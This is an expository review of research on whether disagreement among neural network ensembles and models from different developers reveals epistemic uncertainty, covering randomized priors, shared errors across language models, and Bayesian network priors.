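An ensemble can also agree because nothing in its training makes its members differ. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an agent that learns by acting and collecting rewards. If the agent has not yet received any rewards, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited.

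Their remedy is to add a second network with fixed random weights to each member and train only the first, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Where there are data, the first network learns to cancel the random one. Elsewhere, training doesn't make it do so, and the members' predictions differ.

For linear models with normal priors and normal noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior, provided that each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data. The thermometer shows how it works. The sensor fault and the display fault add up to 4, and each has an N(0, 1) prior. For each member, draw random faults r₁ and r₂ from the prior, then make the smallest change that brings their total to 4. This splits the correction equally, so the sensor fault becomes

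θ₁ = r₁ + (4 − r₁ − r₂) / 2 = 2 + (r₁ − r₂) / 2

Since r₁ − r₂ has a variance of 2, θ₁ follows N(2, 0.5), the correct posterior. The members disagree about the sensor fault and agree exactly about the total, as they should.

Large networks have no such guarantee, but random priors helped in practice. In one test, an agent had to move right at every step across a grid, with a small penalty for each move, to reach the only reward. Random exploration needs roughly 2^N attempts on a grid with N rows. Among the ensembles tested, only the one with random prior functions performed well as N grew to 60, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. It was also the only method to earn any positive reward in the task of swinging a pole upright.

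The researcher still has to choose the scale of the random functions, which affects how much the members disagree where there are no data. Exact posterior samples also have the same weakness as the mutual-information term. For the untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior, nearly all the samples would lie between 0.90 and 0.99, so the prior alone would make the members agree closely.

### When training makes every network agree

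Young proves that without random prior functions, as in ordinary deep ensembles, disagreement between the networks can fall to zero while the mutual-information term stays well above zero.

The proof reuses the noisy two-region construction, where the label in question matches a hidden bit 90% of the time and the data carry no information about the bit. The true term is 0.368 nats.

Suppose the networks in the ensemble train on many simulated problems of this kind, each with its own hidden bit. The bit is 1 in half of the problems, and the data never indicate which half. The best strategy is therefore to predict 0.5 every time, and every network that trains well will converge to it, whatever its seed.

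In an ensemble of posterior samples, half the members would predict 0.1 and half 0.9. Their average would also be 0.5, but their disagreement would be 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, which is the correct value.

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. As the amount of training rose 3,000-fold, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights, so it wasn't even a rough estimate of the true value. Its fall could be mistaken for a sign that the networks were learning the answer.

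Eight networks that all output 0.5 for this reason look the same as eight networks that output 0.5 because their data include a thousand tosses of a fair coin.

The same thing can happen with a confident answer. Suppose the networks train on thousands of coins from one mint, with biases that follow a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Each network will learn to give an untossed coin a 95% chance of heads. If someone asks about an untossed coin from a different mint, all the networks may still answer 95%, although they have no evidence about that mint.

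The theorem assumes that there is only one best prediction, that the network can represent it, and that training reaches it. Real training only approximates these conditions. Young expects the result to matter most for predictors trained across many problems, including those that learn from examples in their input, as language models do.

### When a training setting decides the disagreement

The opposite problem arises when many functions fit the data equally well. Young analyses noise-free linear regression with more weights than training examples. Each model starts from random weights with variance α² and trains by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

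Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the predictions for the training examples. In every other direction, the weights keep their starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is therefore

variance = α² × ‖P x‖²

Here P x is the part of x that lies in the directions the examples leave undetermined, and ‖P x‖² is its squared length.

The thermometer example has only one training example, the total of the two faults. For a question about the sensor fault alone, ‖P x‖² is 1/2. The table gives the ensemble's variance for different starting weights with the same evidence.

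| Scale of starting weights, α | Variance for the sensor fault | Variance for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

Under the N(0, 1) priors, the correct variance for the sensor fault is 0.5, so the ensemble's variance is correct only when α is 1. If each weight has prior variance τ², the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct one. Randomised prior functions work by the same mechanism, but here people usually choose α to make training work well rather than to express a belief.

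Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples. As α varied over a roughly 300-fold range, the observed variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

In this model, any disagreement correctly indicates that the examples leave something open, because the formula's geometric factor is zero for the total and positive for the sensor fault. If α is the same for two questions, the one with the larger undetermined part will also show more disagreement. But the ensemble does not provide a meaningful absolute scale. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag the sensor fault when α = 1 but not when α = 0.1.

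Most real networks probably fall between these two extremes. Das and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights strongly affected an image classifier's accuracy under one training recipe but hardly affected it under another.

### Visible and shared error in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement in language models with up to 671 billion parameters (weights). A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Part of this loss is unavoidable because no model could predict text perfectly. A better model could avoid the rest, which is called the *reducible* loss.

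To combine the models in an ensemble, the researchers average the logarithms of their probabilities and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. The combined prediction never has a higher loss than the average member, and the difference between the two is the *spread*. The reducible loss therefore has two parts:

average member's loss − floor = spread + (combined prediction's loss − floor)

The floor is the unavoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread visible, because it depends on how much the networks disagree, and the remainder invisible, because it includes the errors that all the networks share.

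Suppose the correct probability of some outcome is 0.5 and two models give it 0.8 and 0.9. Their average reducible loss is 0.367 nats. The combined prediction is 0.86, which still has a reducible loss of 0.357 nats. Only 0.010 nats, or 3% of the total, appears as disagreement, because both models are wrong in the same direction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty, which is justified if the models are well calibrated. They tested calibration by fitting corrections to the predicted probabilities of 45 public models. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, although such tests can miss some miscalibration.

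The researchers made 72 comparisons between public models. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families include models that differ only in their seed, with at least three usable seeds at almost every size. Other comparisons used reruns with small changes to the training recipe, or models that differ more, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. The researchers also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. They tested most of the models on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the text had appeared in the training data.

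In every family, the spread shrank in proportion to the number of parameters N raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced the spread by only 17 to 37%, but reduced the shared part by about 32 to 53%. So the visible share of the reducible loss grew with model size.

| Family | Power for the spread | Power for the shared part | Visible share extrapolated to a trillion parameters |
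|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.20 | −0.29 | 19% |
| DataDecide, C4 training data | −0.16 | −0.24 | 17% |
| DataDecide, Dolma training data | −0.15 | −0.26 | 19% |
| Delphi | −0.20 | −0.33 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | −0.12 | −0.28 | 33% |
| Character-level models | −0.08 | −0.17 | 13% |

These powers are approximate. For Pythia, including two smaller model sizes changes the power for the spread from −0.20 to −0.14. The last column is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the main seed comparisons have under ten billion parameters. But if the trends continue, most of the reducible loss still won't show up as disagreement between seeds at a trillion parameters.

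The measured shares were lower, roughly 5 to 15% in the seed ensembles. These figures are already adjusted to estimate the result for an unlimited number of members. With three members, the unadjusted spread is only two-thirds as large.

### How the result depends on the floor

Nobody knows the true floor of the loss, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss any model achieved on the same text, so the true floor should not be higher.

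Delphi's smallest and largest models show why the floor matters. The smallest, with 0.45 billion parameters, has an average loss of 0.665 nats per byte and a spread of 0.0309. The largest, with 9.7 billion parameters, has an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte and a spread of 0.0162.

| Assumed floor | Visible share, smallest Delphi models | Visible share, largest Delphi models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
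| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The trend reverses if the floor is zero, as it did for every public family the researchers checked, but a zero floor is not credible because it would mean that a perfect model could predict every word of a web page with certainty. For the public families, the trend reverses only if the floor is below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. The growth in the visible share therefore seems real within the tested sizes, but its speed is uncertain. The spread does not depend on the floor.

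### Does disagreement pick out the right tokens?

A test for prior-dominated answers has to work on individual questions, so averages over many tokens are only indirectly useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also examined individual predictions. They did not know the correct probabilities, so they used a stronger model's predictions as a reference and measured how far the ensemble members' predictions were from that reference.

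They then tried to predict this distance from the spread and, separately, from the entropy of a single model's prediction. The scores below are for the largest models in each family. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average distance.

| Family | Reference model | Score using spread | Score using entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 |
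| DataDecide | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Disagreement between models is therefore informative about individual tokens. In three of the four families, it was considerably more informative than a single model's entropy, but for the small character-level models, entropy was better at every size.

The test uses Qwen2.5-72B as its reference, so if that model has the same mistaken assumption as the smaller Qwen models, their predictions will be close to the reference and will be scored as accurate. Errors from shared training data are likely to be of this kind.

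Disagreement was also often higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal mathematics than on ordinary web pages, which fits the older finding that ensembles are less certain about unfamiliar inputs. It declined more slowly with model size on the tokens that were hardest to predict. Adding training data beyond a moderate amount made little difference, at least in the character-level models.

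### Cheaper ensembles

Training a large model several times is expensive, and better predictions alone are unlikely to justify it. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on ordinary text had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total budget, so developers have reason to look for cheaper ways to produce several models.

One option is *late branching*, in which the members share the first part of training and then continue separately, with the remaining data in different orders. The researchers tested this on their character-level models. If b is the amount of shared training and T is the total, the proportion of the spread that the ensemble loses, compared with fully independent training, is about

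0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Networks that share the first half of training lose about 63% of the spread between them. Sharing the first 90% loses about 82%, and sharing only the first 0.5% loses about 8%.

The formula cannot hold all the way to the end of training. Models that share all of their training are identical and have no spread, but the formula predicts that their spread falls by only 86%. The evidence also comes only from models with at most 170 million parameters, with one shared parent model at each size.

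LoRA ensembles take even less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained model's weights and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The ensemble members share one base model and differ only in their adapters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their models after 62.5% of training and trained adapters on the remaining data. The spread was two to four times smaller than with late branching from the same point. Late branching had kept only about 30% of the spread, so the LoRA ensembles kept roughly 8 to 15%.

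This may help explain why Taparia and colleagues found that disagreement among five fine-tuned copies of a model predicted wrong answers to trivia questions no better than chance. If the copies share nearly all their training, they will probably share most of their gaps in knowledge.

Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units and treats the resulting variation in predictions as uncertainty. But Osband and colleagues prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the dataset any number of times leaves this variation unchanged. Dropout would therefore give the same uncertainty after one head in two coin tosses as after 500 heads in 1,000.

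Another approach is to reward the members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with late-branching models and increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93 to 106% of the benefit. The extra disagreement came mostly from new errors, so it revealed little about the errors the members already shared.

### Kirsch's uncertainty collapse

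*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a different explanation for the low disagreement among large models. It starts from the fact that if each member of an ensemble is itself the average of many networks, the members will make similar predictions even if the networks inside them disagree strongly.

If each network is equally likely to predict 0.1 or 0.9, the disagreement between single networks is 0.368 nats. It falls to 0.184 between averages of two networks and to about 0.005 between averages of 64. The rest of the disagreement is still present among the networks in each averaged group, but the averages alone don't show it.

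Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Dividing them into fewer, larger groups reduced the measured disagreement on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. It also made the level of disagreement slightly less useful for telling those photographs from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like such a group, because each layer combines the outputs of many units. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. It fell even on photographs of house numbers and pictures of clothing. But disagreement distinguished clothing from digits slightly better when the networks were wider. As in the thermometer example, the scale of the disagreement can be wrong while its ranking of questions is still useful.

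Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement within one wide network by extracting ten smaller networks from it, each using a different subset of its weights. The smaller networks disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is suggestive, but the selection procedure rewarded subsets for differing from each other, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Results for larger pre-trained image classifiers were mixed, and Kirsch accepts that implicit averaging may not be the cause.

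Kirsch also speculates, drawing on the theory of infinitely wide networks, that different starting weights could all lead to the same function. This would require the untrained networks' random outputs to be negligible. Otherwise, those outputs can remain after training wherever the data do not correct them, as the starting weights do in Young's linear model.

### One question among billions of tokens

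Kirsch's finding that disagreement collapses as models grow is compatible with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that disagreement makes up a growing share of the error. Disagreement falls in both accounts, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also find that the error the networks share falls faster.

The visible share can grow even though, as Young proves, disagreement can vanish completely. This is because the visible share is an average over ordinary text, and an unidentified question can be a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in a million depends on a hidden bit like the one in the two-region construction, and every network predicts 0.5 for it. This adds less than 0.0000004 nats to the average loss per token. The visible share for that question is zero, but the average share would be practically the same if the question's share were 100%.

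The uncertainty about such a token might not be reducible. If the hidden bit varies between documents and the text gives no clue to it, 0.5 is the best possible prediction and the uncertainty is irreducible. If the bit is a single fact about the world, a perfect predictor would always give the same prediction, either 0.1 or 0.9, and the networks all share a reducible loss of 0.368 nats on that token. The ensemble shows no disagreement in either case.

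Disagreement between well-trained networks is therefore a good reason to check an answer, since the evidence alone did not lead them all to it. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is well supported, because a new seed changes only a small part of a network's implicit prior and leaves the architecture, training method and mix of training data the same. If the lean towards heads that Gupta and colleagues found in language models comes from the training data, retraining one of those models with ten new seeds would probably produce ten models that all lean towards heads.

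## Is disagreement more informative when the models were trained on different data?

Models from different developers usually differ in training data, architecture and fine-tuning as well as seed, so comparing them varies much more of the implicit prior than changing the seed alone. Their disagreement catches some confident mistakes that repeated sampling from one model misses, but it is harder to interpret because one model may have seen evidence that another has not. Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker support for an answer than it looks.

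### Changing the seed, the architecture or the data

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a standard image classifier with dozens of others. They mostly used models with an accuracy between 74 and 78%, to limit the effect of differences in accuracy. For each pair, they counted the images that only one of the two models classified correctly. This count was lowest when the models differed only in their starting weights. It was higher with different training settings, higher still with different architectures and training objectives, and highest with different datasets.

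The base model had an accuracy of 76.5%. ALIGN, which was trained on web images and their captions, had an accuracy of 75.5%, and combining the two gave 83.4%. When only one model in such a pair was right, it was often the more confident one. This was not true of models that differed only in their starting weights.

The models with the most different errors tended to differ in both their training data and their training objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data. *DataDecide* (2025) provides a cleaner test for language models, with 1,050 models that cover 25 training data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds.

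*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 25 recipes at one size and ten smaller Pythia models that differ only in seed. It measured how often each model gives a higher probability to a sentence that fits a stereotype than to a matching sentence that contradicts it. Nothing in the sentences indicates which is true, so this preference is a good example of an implicit prior.

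On StereoSet, a standard collection of such sentences, the ten seeds' scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. Models trained only on Dolma or only on DCLM, two separately prepared collections of mostly web text, scored 61.0% and 61.9%, a gap no larger than expected between two seeds. Scores for some kinds of stereotype varied much more between seeds. For example, those for physical appearance differed by up to 19 points on another collection. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that replacing one web collection with another leaves much of this prior in place.

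Yahia and colleagues also found a likely reason. In two model families trained on different collections of text, models favoured a stereotyped sentence more strongly if its words occurred together more often in their training text, and this pattern appeared early in training. If the same words occur together at similar rates in two collections, models trained on them will tend to favour the same stereotyped sentences.

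The effect is similarly small in the internal workings of language models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models spread their attention over the tokens of a document. Agreement was 0.82 between models with different seeds, 0.79 between models with the same architecture from different labs, and 0.76 between models from different labs with different data.

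### Catching confident mistakes

A common way to estimate how sure a language model is of an answer is to ask the question several times and see how much the answers vary. This fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore also compare the answers with those of other models. They score how similar two answers are in meaning and calculate

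self-variability = 1 − average similarity between answers from the same model

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-variability

Suppose the similarity is 1 if two answers mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "1912" has no self-variability. If one of four other models also always answers 1912 and the rest always give other years, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it from the cross-model term. If all four always answer 1912, the cross-model term is zero, whether 1912 is correct or a mistake they share.

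Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and ten tasks that included answering questions, translation and summarising. To keep the amount of computation equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Total uncertainty did better on average than self-variability on every task. The gain was largest, at 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-variability, the cross-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it flagged mistakes that the models made consistently.

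The cross-model term works best as a supplement to self-variability. On trivia questions, keeping the 80% of answers with the lowest cross-model term gave 61.8% accuracy. Using self-variability instead gave 69.0%, and using the total gave 70.2%.

The method was most useful where models tended to get the same questions right. It was less useful where they got different questions right, because a model's correct answer often differed from the others' wrong ones. The method therefore relies on correct answers being similar and wrong answers varying. The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers, but misconceptions are also the errors that models are most likely to share. The researchers acknowledge that the method can underestimate uncertainty if all the models have similar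 training data.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

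More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points. On the other leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more, adding about seven points each. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving it, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

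The pattern is even stronger in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

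Two of the hardest questions concerned an attached government resolution that the prompt did not include. If the 15 models had guessed independently among the four options, about four would have answered each question correctly. Instead, none answered one question correctly, and only a single model answered the other correctly. Manrique and colleagues found these cases by looking at the hardest questions, so the cases are not a fair sample. But we would expect this result if the models all made the same assumption about the missing resolution.

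Models' forecasts also seem to agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may explain this. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Forecasters who always answered 0.50 would have perfectly correlated errors even if no better forecast were possible.

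*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four competing developers about the features of 300 writing systems, where the answers don't depend on chance. The models differed in which scripts they described well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the measured correlation depends on the analyst's choices. Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When the researchers reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed each answer option its own difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly and some became slightly negative.

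But they estimated the difficulties from the same models' answers. If every model shares a misconception, the question just looks hard and the shared error doesn't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between the models looked like noise, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

If every model tends to choose the same wrong option, their agreement is misleading whether the cause is difficulty or a shared assumption. The distinction therefore matters less for someone relying on agreement than for someone explaining the errors. A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models would help to tell the two causes apart.

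### How many independent votes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted the most common label as correct and measured a pair's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

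effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

For the nine judges, φ was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall. On the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

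Ten human labels were worth 5.8 votes by the same formula. This comparison favours people, since the answer key is the majority opinion of the same group. Choosing models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found even more redundancy in Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and measured the errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty such answers were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent ones.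 Thirty answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.10.

All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. A shared prior would have this effect, because an estimate based on little information stays close to the middle of the prior. But this tendency explained only 17% of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič leave the cause of the rest open but mention similar training text, the way the questions were built and mistakes in the answer key as possibilities. They also had copies of the same model debate their answers. Three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93% but hardly changed the shared error, so the copies came to agree without becoming much more accurate.

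In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two copies of a Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds (0.36 to 0.39).

Using models from different developers helped much less among the strongest models. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlations among these models barely changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by how weaker open models performed.

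| Study | Group | Average correlation | Effective votes | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
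| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Thirty answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

Hossain and colleagues got the most independent votes by mixing strong and weak models. The average error correlation between a frontier model and an open model was only 0.07. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models, at 91.5% against 93.3%. Some of the mixed group's independence came from mistakes that only the weaker models made.

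### When two models accept the same false claim

People often use one language model to check another and look only at the cases where the two disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how many errors this misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The probability that both accept a false claim, which they call *false agreement*, is

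FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two errors is FA − p₁p₂, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives ρ.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula becomes FA = 0.005 + 0.0654ρ. False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. The last column of the table shows the proportion of the better model's errors on which the other model disagrees.

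| Correlation | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on 15 open models and five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's internal activations whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

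The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the two models come from the same family, and we replace the one with the 5% error rate with a model from a different family. If the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26 but the new model's error rate is 8%, false agreement is still 2.9%. Differences in accuracy can easily outweigh a change in correlation of this size. Across individual pairs of models, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

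These are averages over many claims, and some training data are probably relevant to most of them. On a question that the data don't settle, both error rates could be much higher and the correlation could be close to its maximum.

### Contradictory claims

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also give a lower bound that does not. They pair each claim with its opposite (for example, that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72) and ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and one can tell this without knowing the right answer. The *consistency floor* is the proportion of pairs on which this happens:

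consistency floor = P(both models accept both claims) ≤ FA

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four, both models may have rejected the true claim while accepting the false one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip.

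The models' verdicts alone can't reveal a shared flip, because the same verdicts would have been correct if the other claim in the pair had been true. The rate of shared flips therefore can't be identified from the verdicts either.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for 30 to 78% of the shared errors. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the floor was 2 to 11%. The floor works less well for models that rarely contradict themselves. Two models that both give an untossed coin a 95% chance of heads and a 5% chance of tails are consistent, so the floor is zero even if neither has any evidence about the coin.

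### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

Models can also fail together because of how researchers ask the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, and found that most of the pattern had causes other than shared gaps in knowledge. Such gaps might produce these groups because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge should fail every question that needs it.

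Ali first gave one model the same set of questions many times. What the model has learned does not change between passes, so it cannot explain why certain questions go right together on some passes and wrong together on others. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, Ali detected no groups of questions that behaved this way. Such groups appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a sampling seed or worked examples in the prompt. With a shared seed, a random number that favours the letter "B" for one question also favours it for the others. With shared examples, one model tended to copy their answer letters.

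Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results came from preferences for certain answer letters. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it was usually marked correct when the right option was "A". When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) rather than the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Without that model, the pattern was no stronger than skill and guessing could produce.

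Ali recommends giving every sampled answer its own seed, rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model is right in all four positions. A guess that follows a fixed letter preference has at most a 1/256 chance of passing this test. The weak pattern that remained depended on a few models, including near-duplicates such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Near-duplicates can also inflate a count of how many models agree.

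Letter preferences are unlikely to explain Hamidieh and colleagues' main results, because their models answered in free text. Ali also found that comparing one model's answers with those of two larger models flagged its errors better than comparing 100 of its own samples. But format preferences can make models with the same knowledge disagree, and so can differences in skill. In the Colombian test, the models split on two-thirds of the questions, although each question had a documented legal basis. Much of that disagreement arose because some models had learned the law better than others, so it did not indicate missing evidence.

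Disagreement between developers' models therefore doesn't show that an answer is prior-dominated. The models can also agree when no evidence exists. If five companies' models all give the coin from an unfamiliar mint a 95% chance of heads, they may all have relied on the same web pages about another mint, and asking a sixth company's model would add very little.

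## How can the prior of a neural network be perturbed when nobody wrote it down?

One can change the assumptions inside a single model, rather than compare several models, and see whether its answer changes. Most neural networks have no written prior to edit, but people can change a distribution over the network's weights, the way they train it, or the text they give it. Several of these changes leave the assumption behind an answer unchanged.

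### From a prior on weights to a prior on functions

A *Bayesian neural network* does have an explicit prior, but on its weights. The usual choice gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) note in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that no theory favours this choice over others, and that it is often unclear what a prior on weights means. Someone who asks the network a question cares about the prior that the weight prior implies over functions, that is, over the answers the network might give.

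Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use a toy network that makes the connection easy to see. It has one input x, M hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M) × x

Each hidden unit has an input weight u and an output weight v. However many units there are, the network computes a straight line through the origin, and only the slope (the sum in brackets) affects its predictions.

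If every weight has an N(0, τ²) prior, the slope has a mean of zero and a variance of Mτ⁴. With M = 100 units and τ² = 0.1, that variance is 1. Doubling τ² raises it to 4. But doubling the variance of every u and halving the variance of every v leaves the prior on the slope and all the predictions unchanged, because the two changes cancel in each product.

In a deep network, a small change in the scale of the weights can greatly change the size of the outputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Arbel and colleagues explain that signals in such a network keep a steady size if each weight has a variance of 2/H, where H is the number of units in the previous layer. If the standard deviation of the weights is 5% higher, the signal grows by 5% at every layer, so after 50 layers the untrained network's outputs are about 11 times as large.

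For wide networks, the prior over functions has a known form. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) recounts Radford Neal's proof that a network with one hidden layer and independent normal weights approaches a *Gaussian process* as the layer widens, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The toy network shows why, since its slope is a sum of many independent products, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

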